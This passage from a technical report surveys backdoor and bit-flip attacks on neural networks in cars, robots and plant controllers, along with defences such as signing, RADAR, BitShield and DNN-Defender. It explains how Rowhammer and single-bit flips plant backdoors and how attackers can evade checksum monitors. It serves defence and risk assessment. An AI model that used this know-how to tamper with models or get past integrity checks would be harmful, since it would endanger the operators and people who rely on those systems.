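A planner, the software that chooses the car's path, can reject outputs that make no sense. If a poisoned lane model shifted the lines sideways in only some frames, a planner could compare successive frames and ignore the jumps. A steady shift would be harder to detect without a map or another sensor. The policy that Chen and colleagues attacked controls the steering directly, so their experiment had no separate planner to reject its outputs.

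A safety monitor checks the final command against fixed limits, such as a minimum distance from other vehicles. The survey describes one such research system, which replaces the planned path with a backup whenever the plan breaks a safety constraint. A monitor could prevent a swerve into another car, provided it did not rely on the poisoned model to locate that car.

Monitors are less likely to stop a harmful action that looks safe. Chen and colleagues also trained policies to brake suddenly when a trigger appeared, and these policies then failed 53 to 100 per cent of their trips. Many monitors would treat braking as the safe choice, even on a motorway with traffic close behind. A limit on a robot arm's speed or force would not stop the arm from putting an object in the wrong place.

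Later retraining weakens some backdoors but may not remove them. When Liao and colleagues trained a poisoned lane model further on clean images, the attack's success rate fell only from 74 to 64 per cent. Retraining might work better if the new data included correctly labelled examples of the trigger. The clean data in that study included only 129 images with cone-like objects and none with mud-like textures. A developer who added thousands of correctly labelled cones could dilute the poison, as genuine records did in the tank example, but this would happen by chance only if the trigger was common.

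Attackers may also design backdoors to persist when a developer fine-tunes the model for a new use. *Inject Once Survive Later*, a 2026 paper on vision-language-action models, addresses this kind of backdoor. Shuai and colleagues note that developers often adapt world models from published models or outside recordings, so a lasting backdoor in a popular model could end up in many products. An attacker could also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data, by changing the model's parameters in memory.

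The studies also tend to assume that the developer isn't looking for a backdoor. Shuai and colleagues, for example, assume that the developer tests mainly on ordinary scenes. A company that scanned its data and models for backdoors, or tested its models on scenes with unusual road users, would be harder to fool.

For an attack on a single car, evasion has better evidence than poisoning, since Nassi and colleagues stopped real cars with phantom figures. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect many vehicles at once, or to cause a specific action that a false image could not. That attacker would need a trigger common enough to reach many cars but rare enough to stay hidden during testing, and the traffic figures from Chen and colleagues suggest this would be difficult in a large fleet.

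## Changing the parameters of a deployed model

An attacker who cannot influence a model's training may still be able to change its parameters afterwards. The simplest methods need permission to write to a file or to memory. Researchers have also ruined models and inserted backdoors by causing hardware faults, which don't require that permission, and in some cases they flipped only one bit. Most of those experiments used PCs or graphics cards on which the attacker could already run a program, and few plant controllers resemble those systems.

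### Routes to the parameters

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model file or an update | Write access to the storage, or control of the system that sends updates | The whole model | Until someone installs a clean file |
| Altering firmware | A way to install firmware, or a flaw in the program that accepts it | The model and the code that loads it | Through restarts, until someone installs clean firmware |
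| Writing to memory from compromised software | Control of the operating system, or of a peripheral that can reach memory directly | The whole model | Until the device reloads the model |
| Inducing a hardware fault | A program that shares the memory, or the device itself and laboratory equipment | Usually a few bits, and only where the hardware is weak | Until the device reloads the model, if the fault is in working memory |

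Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, give examples of each route, including a rootkit (malicious software with the operating system's highest privileges), compromised firmware in a disk drive or graphics card, and a plug-in device that writes to memory without going through the processor. They do not demonstrate these break-ins. They assume the attacker can already write to the parameters, then measure how much damage a few changes do.

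An attacker with full write access has little reason to make only a few changes. They can train a backdoored copy of the model on their own computer and replace the deployed model with it. If they control a vendor's update system and can get past any signature check, the same corrupted file may reach every customer. Changing even one bit of a file changes its digital fingerprint, so a fingerprint check can detect small changes as well as large ones, although Galil and colleagues argue that small changes are stealthier. The number of bits matters mainly to an attacker who has to rely on hardware faults.

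### What one bit can do

Many models store each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, which is a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold the exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold a fraction *m* between 0 and 1:

value = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*)

The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

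| Bit flipped in 0.75 | New value |
|---|---|
| Second bit of the fraction | 0.875 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. Most trained parameters lie between −1 and 1, where this bit is always 0, so flipping it could enlarge almost any of them by this factor. A single parameter this large can outweigh all the others in its layer.

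Smaller devices often use quantised models, which store each parameter as a signed 8-bit integer and multiply it by a shared scale. The top bit of the integer contributes −128 when it is 1. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. With a scale of 0.01, the parameter changes from 0.03 to −1.25. Flipping one bit can change the integer by at most 128, so the parameter cannot become extremely large, as a floating-point parameter can.

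Flipping bits also limits the values an attacker can choose. If the tank model stores its parameter of 2 in 32-bit form, one flip can turn it into −2, 0, 3, 4 or various other numbers, but nothing between 0 and 2. Changing it to 1.5, as in the earlier example, would take nine flips, whereas an attacker who can write to the file can enter 1.5 directly.

### Why most flips do little

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) used software to flip individual bits in 19 image-recognition models. In nearly every model, 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters contained at least one bit that reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth when flipped. For most models, the worst single flip reduced accuracy by more than 90 per cent.

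Serious damage came mainly from changes to a parameter's exponent, especially its highest bit, and only when a bit changed from 0 to 1. In VGG16, a widely used model, 42.1 per cent of the sampled parameters were vulnerable through that highest bit. A random flip has one chance in 32 of hitting it, so the chance of serious damage is 42.1 / 32, or about 1.3 per cent. About 50 random flips would give an even chance of serious damage.

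Models are much less sensitive to random flips that cannot produce enormous numbers. Galil and colleagues found that flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce the accuracy of many image-recognition models. Yet two well-chosen sign flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, another common model, by 99.8 per cent. One or two such flips also crippled models that locate objects in an image, a task closer to what a car's camera system does.

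Selection makes such a difference because parameters vary greatly in influence. For a small change,

change in output ≈ gradient × change in parameter

Most parameters in a large network have little influence on the output, and the effects of random changes partly cancel out. But an attacker who knows the model can calculate the gradient for each parameter, multiply it by the change in the parameter's value that flipping a particular bit would cause, and pick the bits with the highest results.

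Galil and colleagues found a simpler method that needs neither data nor gradients. They reverse the signs of the largest parameters in the model's earliest layers. These layers typically contain filters that detect edges, and all later layers depend on them. Spreading the flips across different filters works better than flipping several signs in one, because a second flip in the same filter can partly undo the first.

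Hong and colleagues found that when a small digit-recognition model was stored as 8-bit integers, flipping a single bit could no longer reduce its accuracy by a tenth. But they measured only accuracy, which a backdoor can leave unchanged. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, report that flipping one bit can plant a backdoor in a quantised model, with an average success rate of 98.9 per cent and no average loss of accuracy.

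### Flipping bits without write access

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second. A Rowhammer attack accesses one row rapidly and repeatedly, which makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker's program accesses only its own memory, so the operating system has no forbidden access to block.

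The attacker can flip only certain bits. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of 128 megabytes of memory in which only 0.036 per cent of the cells would flip. The attacker has to find one of these cells in the right position within a page (a 4-kilobyte block of memory) and then get the system to put the target parameter there.

Tol and colleagues calculated how an attacker's chance of finding a suitable page falls as more flips are needed in the same page. If each page contains 34 weak cells, an attacker searching 128 megabytes is almost certain to find a page that suits one required flip. The chance is about 3 per cent for two flips and 0.003 per cent for three. These figures may overstate the attacker's chances, because the average across the whole area they tested was about 12 weak cells a page, which would reduce the chance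 for two flips to about 0.4 per cent. Later researchers therefore tried to achieve more with fewer flips.

Hong and colleagues had already estimated the damage an attacker could do without knowing anything about the model or controlling which of the program's bits flipped. They simulated Rowhammer using records of the weak cells in 12 sets of memory chips, with up to 300 attempts per run. On average, 15.6 out of 25 runs caused serious damage, but the number ranged from 24 on the weakest chips to one on the chips with the fewest weak cells. In that one run, a single flip reduced the model's accuracy by more than 99 per cent.

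The figure of 99 per cent often attached to the study by Hong and colleagues comes from an extreme case in a simulation. They had first built the attack on a physical machine, but abandoned that approach because results from their own memory chips would have been hard to generalise.

### From broken models to backdoors

Tol and colleagues planted a backdoor on real hardware. They used Rowhammer to change 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a model that classifies small photographs while the model was in memory. The attacker needed no administrator rights but knew the model's design and every parameter. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 92 per cent with the trigger and an accuracy of 89 per cent without it, while the introduction gives 94 and 91 per cent.

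*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that requires flipping only one bit. The attacker starts with a bit they can flip and then designs a trigger to suit it, whereas earlier attacks started with a trigger and searched for the parameters that would make the model respond to it.

In one of their examples, the bit flip changes a parameter in the model's last layer from 0.75 to 1.5. The model multiplies a signal from the previous layer by this parameter and adds the result to the score for the attacker's chosen class. On an ordinary image the signal is about 0.1, so the flip raises the score by only 0.075. The trigger raises the signal to 10, so the altered parameter adds 15 to the score. The signal also feeds into the other classes' scores, but their parameters are smaller, so the chosen class scores highest.

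Flipping the highest exponent bit would be useless for a backdoor, because the parameter would become so large that the model would also fail on ordinary images. The attacker wants a change just large enough to alter the model's output when the trigger is present.

Li and colleagues located 22,918 cells that would flip on two PCs, one with DDR3 memory and the other with DDR4. On average, OneFlip succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. Its success rate was 99.35 per cent on a test model that recognised German road signs.

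Those rates are for triggers added to digital images, and a printed trigger seen through a car's camera might work less often. The attacker in the study also knew all the model's parameters and had some suitable images. OneFlip needs only one precisely placed flip instead of several, but the attacker must still get a program onto the machine.

### Attacks that need less knowledge

Companies often keep their parameters secret but build their models on published designs. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew only the design. They targeted models compiled into stand-alone programs for a particular processor, a format common on phones and other small devices.

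In these programs, the instructions that carry out the model's calculations are stored in memory as ordinary code. The attack flips bits in that code without changing the parameters. It has the same effect on the output as parameter tampering, but a check that covered only the parameters would miss it.

To find vulnerable bits, the researchers compiled models with the victim's design but different parameters. Bits that were vulnerable in many of these copies were likely to be vulnerable in the victim's program too. The method picked a vulnerable bit about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a simpler baseline search. Using Rowhammer on DDR4 memory, the researchers needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce a classifier to random guessing. Quantised models were no safer.

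Partial knowledge of a model can also help an attacker tamper with its parameters. Developers often take a public model, keep its early layers and retrain the rest for a new purpose. Hong and colleagues found that every vulnerable parameter they identified in the unchanged layers of a public model was still vulnerable in the retrained model. An attacker could therefore download the public model and take as long as needed to study it.

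An attacker who has the device itself can also use a laser to change the model's parameters. *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection* (2023) reports a successful bit-flip attack on a 32-bit Cortex-M microcontroller, a small processor of the kind built into many appliances and control devices. For security testing, the researchers used simulations to choose the most sensitive bits and then induced the faults with a laser, which can hit a chosen spot at a chosen moment. Of the devices in these experiments, this microcontroller is the closest to an industrial controller.

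### Graphics cards

Large models mostly run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have their own type of memory. Until 2025, nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on GPU memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) induced eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Some of these flips could change the highest exponent bit of a parameter stored in 16-bit form. A single flip in each of five image-recognition models reduced their accuracy by between 56 and 80 per cent.

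This attack requires the attacker and the victim to share the card, as they might in the cloud. It also assumes that the owner has switched off error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. On these cards, ECC can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence.

Researchers soon found uses for GPU bit flips beyond damaging one model. In *GPUBreach* (2026), they flipped a bit in a page table, which determines the parts of memory a program can reach. This gave them ordinary write access to the memory of both the graphics card and the main processor, so they no longer had to limit how many bits they changed. They used this access to tamper with models and steal cryptographic keys. They carried out the full attack with real flips on one card and tested the later steps on others with simulated flips.

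Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a more intensive way of hammering the memory. With ECC off, they produced about 73,000 to 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards. The A6000 had about 114,000, compared with 16 in the 2025 study.

This many flips can overwhelm ECC. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the card until it was reset. When three bits flipped in the same 16 bytes, the hardware sometimes "corrected" them to the wrong value without reporting an error. Lin and colleagues used such errors to gain full control of the computer. They did not alter a model, but someone with that control could do so by the method in *GPUBreach*.

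### A robot arm with altered parameters

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how altering a model's parameters affects the robot it controls. They stored the parameters of several vision-language-action models as 8-bit integers and changed selected bits in software. On one set of simulated tasks, flipping three selected bits reduced the success rate from 88 per cent to zero, while flipping 300 random bits left it at 80 per cent.

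The three flips altered each movement only slightly, but the robot based its next movement on what it saw after the last one, so the errors built up over about 200 steps. In the longest tasks, one flip was enough to make the robot fail.

The number of flips needed to make a model fail also depended on its design. Models that output each movement directly failed after one to five flips, while those that refine random noise into a movement over several steps took roughly 100 to 300.

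In a test on a physical arm, a collaborator wrote the changed values into the model, so the test confirmed the effect of the changes but did not demonstrate a hardware attack. The arm placed a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 trials with the original model, 16 of 20 with the equivalent of 100 random bit flips, and none of 20 with 100 chosen flips. Gao and colleagues explicitly do not claim that anyone could deliver 100 to 300 flips through hardware. The one to five flips that broke the more fragile designs are within the range of earlier Rowhammer experiments, provided that the right bits happen to fall on weak memory cells.

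They also tried to make a simulated robot fail only when a trigger appeared, but it failed on ordinary tasks too. *FlipVLA* (2026) concerns backdoors planted in such models through bit flips alone, so other researchers are pursuing the same goal.

| Study | Hardware | What the attacker knows | Flips | Outcome | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Records of 12 sets of memory chips | Nothing about the model | One in the extreme case | Over 99% of accuracy lost in that case | Simulated |
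| Tol and colleagues | Computer memory | The full model | 10 | Backdoor, 92% success | Physical |
| *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks* | 32-bit microcontroller | The parameters | A sensitive set chosen by simulation | Successful bit-flip attack | Physical, by laser |
| Li and colleagues (OneFlip) | PCs with DDR3 and DDR4 memory | The full model | 1 | Backdoor, 99.6% average success | Rowhammer run on both PCs |
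| Chen and colleagues | DDR4 memory | The model's design | 1.4 on average | Accuracy reduced to guessing | Physical |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | NVIDIA A6000, ECC off | Which memory cells are weak | 1 | Accuracy down by 56–80% | Physical |
| *GPUBreach* | NVIDIA graphics cards | Where the page tables are | 1 in a page table | Control of memory, including models | Physical on one card, simulated on others |
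| Lin and colleagues (2026) | NVIDIA A6000, ECC on | Which memory cells are weak | 2 or 3 close together | Crashes and control of the computer | Physical |
| Gao and colleagues | Robot arm | The full model | Equivalent of 100 | No successes in 20 trials | Emulated in software |

### Vehicles and industrial controllers

None of these experiments attacked a vehicle's computer or a working PLC. Every physical Rowhammer attack began with the attacker's program running on the same machine as the victim's. Cloud customers may share a machine in this way, but a PLC normally runs only what its engineers have installed. An intruder who can load new programs onto a PLC can usually interfere with the process directly.

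Rowhammer would help an intruder who had gained only limited access. If a vehicle's computer ran both a driving model and a less trusted program with few privileges, an attacker who took over that program could use memory faults to alter the model. This would require the two programs to share memory and the memory to have suitable weak cells. Hong and colleagues' results ranged from 1 success in 25 to 24 in 25, which suggests that nobody should assume an attack would succeed or fail without testing the particular chips.

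A remotely hosted model matches the experiments more closely. A plant that relies on a model running on a shared GPU may be exposed to the cloud provider's other customers. Such a model is more likely to give advice or forecasts than to control a valve within milliseconds, so the damage would probably be less direct.

Laser attacks do not require shared hardware, but they do require specialised equipment and physical access to the device. An intruder who can open the control cabinet could more simply rewire a sensor or swap the controller. Each laser attack also affects only one device, whereas a corrupted update could affect a whole fleet.

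Error-correcting memory makes silent changes harder, though Li and colleagues note that most consumer computers lack it. The crashes it causes may also be a problem in a control system. Lin and colleagues report that recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. If each recovery took that long, an error after every hour of normal running would make the card unavailable for a quarter of the time. An attacker who only wants to stop a robot or cut off an operator's view of the system could do so by causing crashes, without corrupting the model.

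Restarting a device removes a change made only in working memory, as long as the stored copy is clean. An attacker would have to repeat the change every time a car restarted and reloaded its models, while a plant that runs for months between shutdowns could use a corrupted model throughout. A restart does not prevent another attack, because Li and colleagues found that the same memory cells remained weak after rebooting. It can also destroy the evidence, since an investigator would then find only the clean stored file.

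The sceptics' point about easier attacks is strongest when the attacker only wants to break the model, because a model that suddenly guesses at random would soon attract attention. An attacker who wants a hidden, lasting change would do better to replace a file or alter firmware than to flip a few bits in memory. The people and systems that supply updates are therefore a more likely weak point than the memory chips for most plants and vehicles that run their own models.

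## Detecting changes to stored or running parameters

Standard cryptographic checks can reveal any change to a stored model file. Changes to the copy a device is running are harder to detect, because they can happen after the device has checked the file. Researchers have developed checks that run alongside a model and slow it down by a few per cent. These catch most of the bit-flip attacks they were built for, though the main results come from simulations. Operators also face a difficult decision when an alarm is raised, because switching off a model that controls a physical process can be dangerous.

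### Checking a stored model

The fingerprint used in model signing is a cryptographic hash, often 256 bits long. For modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An operator can also record a file's hash without signing it and later compare it with a newly computed hash, but this check won't detect a change if an attacker replaces both the file and the recorded hash.

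Model signing closes that gap, because an attacker without the secret key cannot sign the altered file. But old files keep their valid signatures, so an attacker could restore a model that the operator withdrew because it missed a certain fault. To prevent this, the operator can include a version number in the signed file and set the device to reject any version older than the last one it accepted.

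The signature check is a program too, and an attacker who controls the device could swap it for one that accepts everything. Secure boot protects against this. When the device starts, a small piece of unalterable code checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after it. The chain protects the model only if the designers extend it as far as the program that loads the model.

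Attestation lets an operator confirm remotely what a device has loaded. A security chip in the device records the hash of each program and file as it is loaded. When the operator requests the list of hashes, the chip signs it together with a random number sent with the request, so an attacker can't answer with an old list. An operator with 500 controllers could use this to find the one that had loaded the wrong model.

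| Method | What a successful check proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the recorded hash | An attacker replaces both |
| Signature | The holder of the key approved this file | An attacker steals the key or restores an old signed file |
| Secure boot | The device started with approved software | An attacker exploits a flaw in that software later |
| Attestation | The device loaded the listed software and model | The model changes in memory after loading |

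### Between the file and the memory

Suppose a controller checks its model, copies it into memory and runs for three months. If a Rowhammer attack changes the copy in memory an hour after the check, the stored file will still have the right hash and a valid signature. A new attestation would also look normal, because the chip recorded the hashes when the model loaded.

A controller that checks its memory every hour and makes a decision every 100 milliseconds makes 36,000 decisions between checks. The check also has to cover the right copy of the model. Computers often keep recently used files in memory, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that many earlier attacks on real machines changed a model in this file cache. The paper's own attack changes the separate working copy that a program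 makes while loading the model, so rereading the file would not reveal the change.

It is safest to check data every time the program uses them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes this for the blocks of temporary data that language-model servers reuse. The server recomputes a block's hash at each reuse and, if the hash has changed, discards the block and recalculates it from the model. A device cannot recalculate a model's parameters this way, so it needs a trusted copy of them.

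### Parity and regrouping

Hashing a large model before every output can take too long, so researchers use simpler checksums. The simplest is parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

For example, a device might store eight parameters as 8-bit integers and check only the highest bit of each, because flipping that bit does the most damage. It divides the parameters into two groups of four and stores the parity of each group's highest bits somewhere safe.

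| | Parameters 1–4 | Parity | Parameters 5–8 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| Flip in parameter 2 | 0 0 0 0 | 0, alarm | 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| Flips in parameters 2 and 3 | 0 0 1 0 | 1, no alarm | 1 0 0 1 | 0 |

One flip changes the parity, but a second flip in the same group changes it back. If the device instead puts the odd-numbered parameters in one group and the even-numbered ones in another, the original bits are 0 0 1 0 (parity 1) in the odd group and 1 0 0 1 (parity 0) in the even group. Flipping the bits of parameters 2 and 3 changes the groups to 0 1 1 0 (parity 0) and 0 0 0 1 (parity 1), so the device detects an error in both.

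An attacker who knew the new grouping could flip parameters 2 and 4 instead, so the grouping has to be secret. If the device assigns *n* parameters at random to groups of *G*, the chance that two particular flips land in the same group is

(*G* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

This is 43 per cent for eight parameters in groups of four, but only about 1 per cent for 10,000 parameters in groups of 100.

### RADAR

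*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes a checksum method that adds up the 8-bit weights in each group and stores two bits about the sum. Flipping the highest bit of a weight changes the sum by 128. One stored bit records whether the sum contains an odd or even number of whole 128s, so it detects a single flip. The other does the same for 256s, so it detects two flips in the same direction. Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out, so the method uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. An attacker then can't tell which flips will cancel. The method also groups weights that are far apart in memory.

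The researchers simulated an attack that flips ten selected bits, 100 times on each of two image classifiers. On the larger one, ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips. It therefore missed 4 per cent of flips, but it should miss a far smaller share of attacks, because one detected flip is enough to raise the alarm. In a separate simulation with ten random flips of the highest bits in a layer of 512 weights, RADAR missed about one attack in 100,000 with groups of 32 weights.

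RADAR checks the weights as the processor fetches them, before the model uses them. On a simulated processor with eight small cores, this increased ResNet-18's processing time per image from 3.27 to 3.33 seconds, or 1.8 per cent. A smaller model slowed down by 5.3 per cent, from 66.3 to 69.8 milliseconds. The stored checksums took up less than 10 kilobytes for either model. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, would have slowed ResNet-18 by about 10 per cent.

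When RADAR finds an altered group of weights, it sets every weight in that group to zero. The ten bit flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 per cent, and zeroing the altered groups restored it to between 61 and 66 per cent, depending on the group size. The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy of more than 69 per cent, which the detailed results do not support.

Zeroing works in large networks because most weights are already close to zero. In the tank model, setting *w* to 0 would be disastrous because the model would predict that pumping never raises the water level. Even in a large network, zeroing produces a slightly different model that nobody has tested in the plant.

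### Other checks during operation

Error-correcting codes for general memory can also protect a model's weights, but they can repair only a limited number of errors in each block of data. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores the extra information these codes need in the least important bits of the weights themselves, so it takes up no extra memory. It also uses a secret key to scatter neighbouring weights across different blocks, for the same reason that regrouping helps with parity. In one test, flipping 500 selected bits reduced a classifier's accuracy to 10.1 per cent, and the code restored it to 94.9 per cent. When neighbouring weights shared a block, such attacks left between 9 and 49 blocks beyond repair. Scattering the weights reduced this number to zero in five of six settings.

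The basic version of this scheme assumes that no errors reach the layers containing the hidden information. That is reasonable for errors from a local fault, but an attacker who knew about the scheme would have good reason to target those layers.

In a method called NeuroPots, the defender increases the influence of selected neurons (the small units that make up a network) so that an attacker's search for the most damaging bits leads to these decoys. The device then needs to check only the decoys. *Crossfire* (2025) points out that NeuroPots does not detect changes to other neurons, so it cannot guarantee that a repair has restored the whole model to its original state.

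A device can also run its model on test inputs with known outputs. The clean tank model predicts a rise of 4 after two minutes of pumping, so an output of 3 would reveal that *w* had changed to 1.5. The test can also expose damage to the program or the processor. But, like ordinary accuracy tests, it would miss a backdoor unless one of the inputs contained the trigger.

Other designs monitor the hardware instead of the weights. *BARE-AI* (2026) reports using built-in performance monitors to detect up to 98 per cent of attacks on vision models.

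### BitShield and compiled models

Checks on the weights miss attacks on a compiled model's instructions, such as the one by Chen and colleagues. An attacker who can change the instructions can also disable the check. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one flipped bit makes the program skip a checksum comparison.

The BitShield defence adds two protections when the developer compiles the model. Before each layer runs, the program computes a checksum of its own instructions and deliberately crashes if the checksum is wrong.

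The other protection is a monitor that measures how far the model's output for each input is from an even guess across all possible classes, then calculates the gradient of that distance with respect to the last layer's parameters. The developer records the range of this gradient's total size on the training data, and BitShield raises an alarm when a new value falls well outside it. The monitor can unscramble some of its own numbers only with the correct checksum, so a change to the instructions is likely to disturb it too.

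The researchers simulated attackers who had full knowledge of the model and the defence. They tested three types of attack on memory with five levels of vulnerability, and counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy by at least 3 per cent without being detected or causing a crash.

| Attack | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
|---|---|---|
| Changing instructions for maximum damage | 100% | 0% |
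| Changing instructions for slight damage | 100% | 0% |
| Changing weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |
| Average | 98.8% | 2.5% |

The study's main figure is that BitShield stops 97.5 per cent of attacks, but this counts attacks on instructions twice as heavily as the attack on weights. For parameter tampering alone, BitShield stops 92.5 per cent. When the attacker could avoid up to 90 per cent of the bits to evade the monitor, 15.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. These did less harm than attacks on unprotected models, leaving an average accuracy of 54 per cent rather than 11 per cent.

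Nearly half of the attacks on instructions failed because the attacker could not find a bit that was both weak enough to flip and safe from BitShield. The defence might therefore perform worse on memory with more weak cells than the researchers simulated.

BitShield slowed the models by 2.5 per cent on average and by 8.2 per cent at most. It raised no false alarms on ordinary test images and flagged at most 1.3 per cent of images from unrelated datasets. Data from an industrial plant would be a harder test, because the inputs become less like the training data as the process drifts. The experiments covered only classifiers. BitShield also does not repair the weights.

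Chen and colleagues also compared defences against attackers who changed weights and tried to evade detection. NeuroPots stopped all these attacks, but it reduced the models' ordinary accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and slowed them by 3.9 per cent. An operator worried only about changes to weights might reasonably prefer it.

### Preventing the flips

*DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) is designed to stop Rowhammer from changing the parameters at all. It moves the rows of memory that hold important parameters before the attacker can make the thousands of accesses needed to flip a bit. Copying a row restores the charge in its cells, so the attacker has to start again, even if they know the row's new location.

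The defender decides which rows to protect by running the attacker's search for damaging bits, then repeating the search with the bits already found excluded. In simulation, flipping 20 selected bits reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy from 91.7 to 10.9 per cent. With DNN-Defender, accuracy stayed at 91.7 per cent after an attacker tried to flip 1,150 bits. But this result mostly follows from the assumptions, because the defence was protecting 1,150 bits and the simulation treated protected bits as safe.

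The tests against an attacker who also targeted unprotected bits are more informative. On another classifier, increasing the number of protected bits from 2,000 to 8,000 forced the attacker to make about six times as many additional flips. With 24,000 bits protected, flips chosen by the attacker did little more damage than random ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need about 1,200 days to defeat the system on memory where a flip takes 4,000 accesses.

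DNN-Defender needs new processor instructions and a modified memory controller, so an operator could not just install it on existing equipment. It also does not stop an attacker who can write to the parameters directly. Keeping each program's data in physically separate memory also prevents Rowhammer attacks between programs. Abumandour and colleagues cite a system called Citadel that does this and uses 7.2 per cent more memory on average. A controller that runs no untrusted programs gets much the same protection without the extra memory.

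### Attacks designed around the defences

The RADAR paper tested an attacker who knew the method but not the secret key or the grouping, and who flipped ten extra bits in the opposite direction to cancel the changes in the group sums. Detection dropped sharply when neighbouring weights shared a group, but stayed near its usual level when each group contained scattered weights. An attacker could also avoid the highest bits and flip the next ones down, which takes about 30 flips instead of ten. RADAR can detect these flips by keeping a third bit for each group.

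The attack by Abumandour and colleagues targets small sets of parameters that quantised models keep at higher precision, such as the constants a layer adds to its results. Many defences do not cover these parameters. The researchers therefore argue that their attack would get past RADAR and NeuroPots. They also argue that BitShield would not help models that run in ordinary software frameworks instead of as compiled programs. They did not test the attack against any of these defences. Their argument about RADAR is convincing, but the gap looks easy to close, because these parameters take up so little space that checking every bit of them should take little computation.

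The researchers also tested two other defences. One limits each layer's output to its normal range, and it made no difference to the attack's success rate. The other, DeepDyve, runs a smaller model alongside the main one and repeats the main model's calculation whenever the two disagree. After the researchers had attacked both models, DeepDyve flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs, compared with 9 per cent before. Repeating the calculation did not correct the errors, because the main model still had the wrong parameters, but an operator would almost certainly notice the jump in disagreements.

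### After the alarm

Li and colleagues list three responses to an attack on a model's weights. The system can stop making decisions, download a clean copy or let a secondary system take over. They developed zeroing because these options can take too long. How long is too long depends on the physical process:

time available = distance to the safety limit / speed of approach

If a pump is raising the water by 2 centimetres a minute and the level is 30 centimetres below the rim, there are 15 minutes to act. If a car is half a metre from the edge of its lane and drifting towards it at half a metre per second, there is one second to act.

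Stopping is safe only if the process is safe without the model. Switching off a pump that fills a tank prevents an overflow, but switching off a cooling pump may cause an accident. BitShield's deliberate crash suits an online image service better than a controller with no backup. It could also help an attacker who only wants to stop the machine, as could the crashes that error-correcting memory can cause. If the model only detects anomalies, the plant can usually keep running while operators treat the detector as out of service and rely on fixed alarms.

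Reloading the model restores its full performance, provided the device has a clean copy that the running programs cannot overwrite. The device should check the copy's signature again before loading it, in case someone has altered the file too. It should also load the copy into a different area of memory, because the weak cells are still there and the attacker may still be active. If the alarm returns after several reloads, the device needs another way to keep the process under control.

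A simpler controller can take over in the meantime. For the tank, it might switch the pump on below 90 centimetres and off above 110. This would hold the level less precisely than a good learned model, but an engineer can check the whole rule. The backup has to be ready before the alarm, and it must not depend on the corrupted model for its readings.

Handing control to a person also takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in that time, so something else has to steer and brake until then. Plant operators often have longer, but they need to know which figures on their screens come from sensors and which from the suspect model.

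### Attacks, faults and authorised updates

An alarm shows that the parameters have changed, but not why. Ageing chips, radiation and low voltage can flip bits without an attacker, and engineers change parameters whenever they update a model.

| Cause | Evidence to look for | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised update | A valid new signature and a matching maintenance record | Replace the stored hashes and checksums |
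| Hardware fault | A few scattered flips, and more errors when engineers test the memory | Replace the memory |
| Attack | Changes to the most influential parameters, or an unknown program on the device | Isolate the device and look for the intruder |

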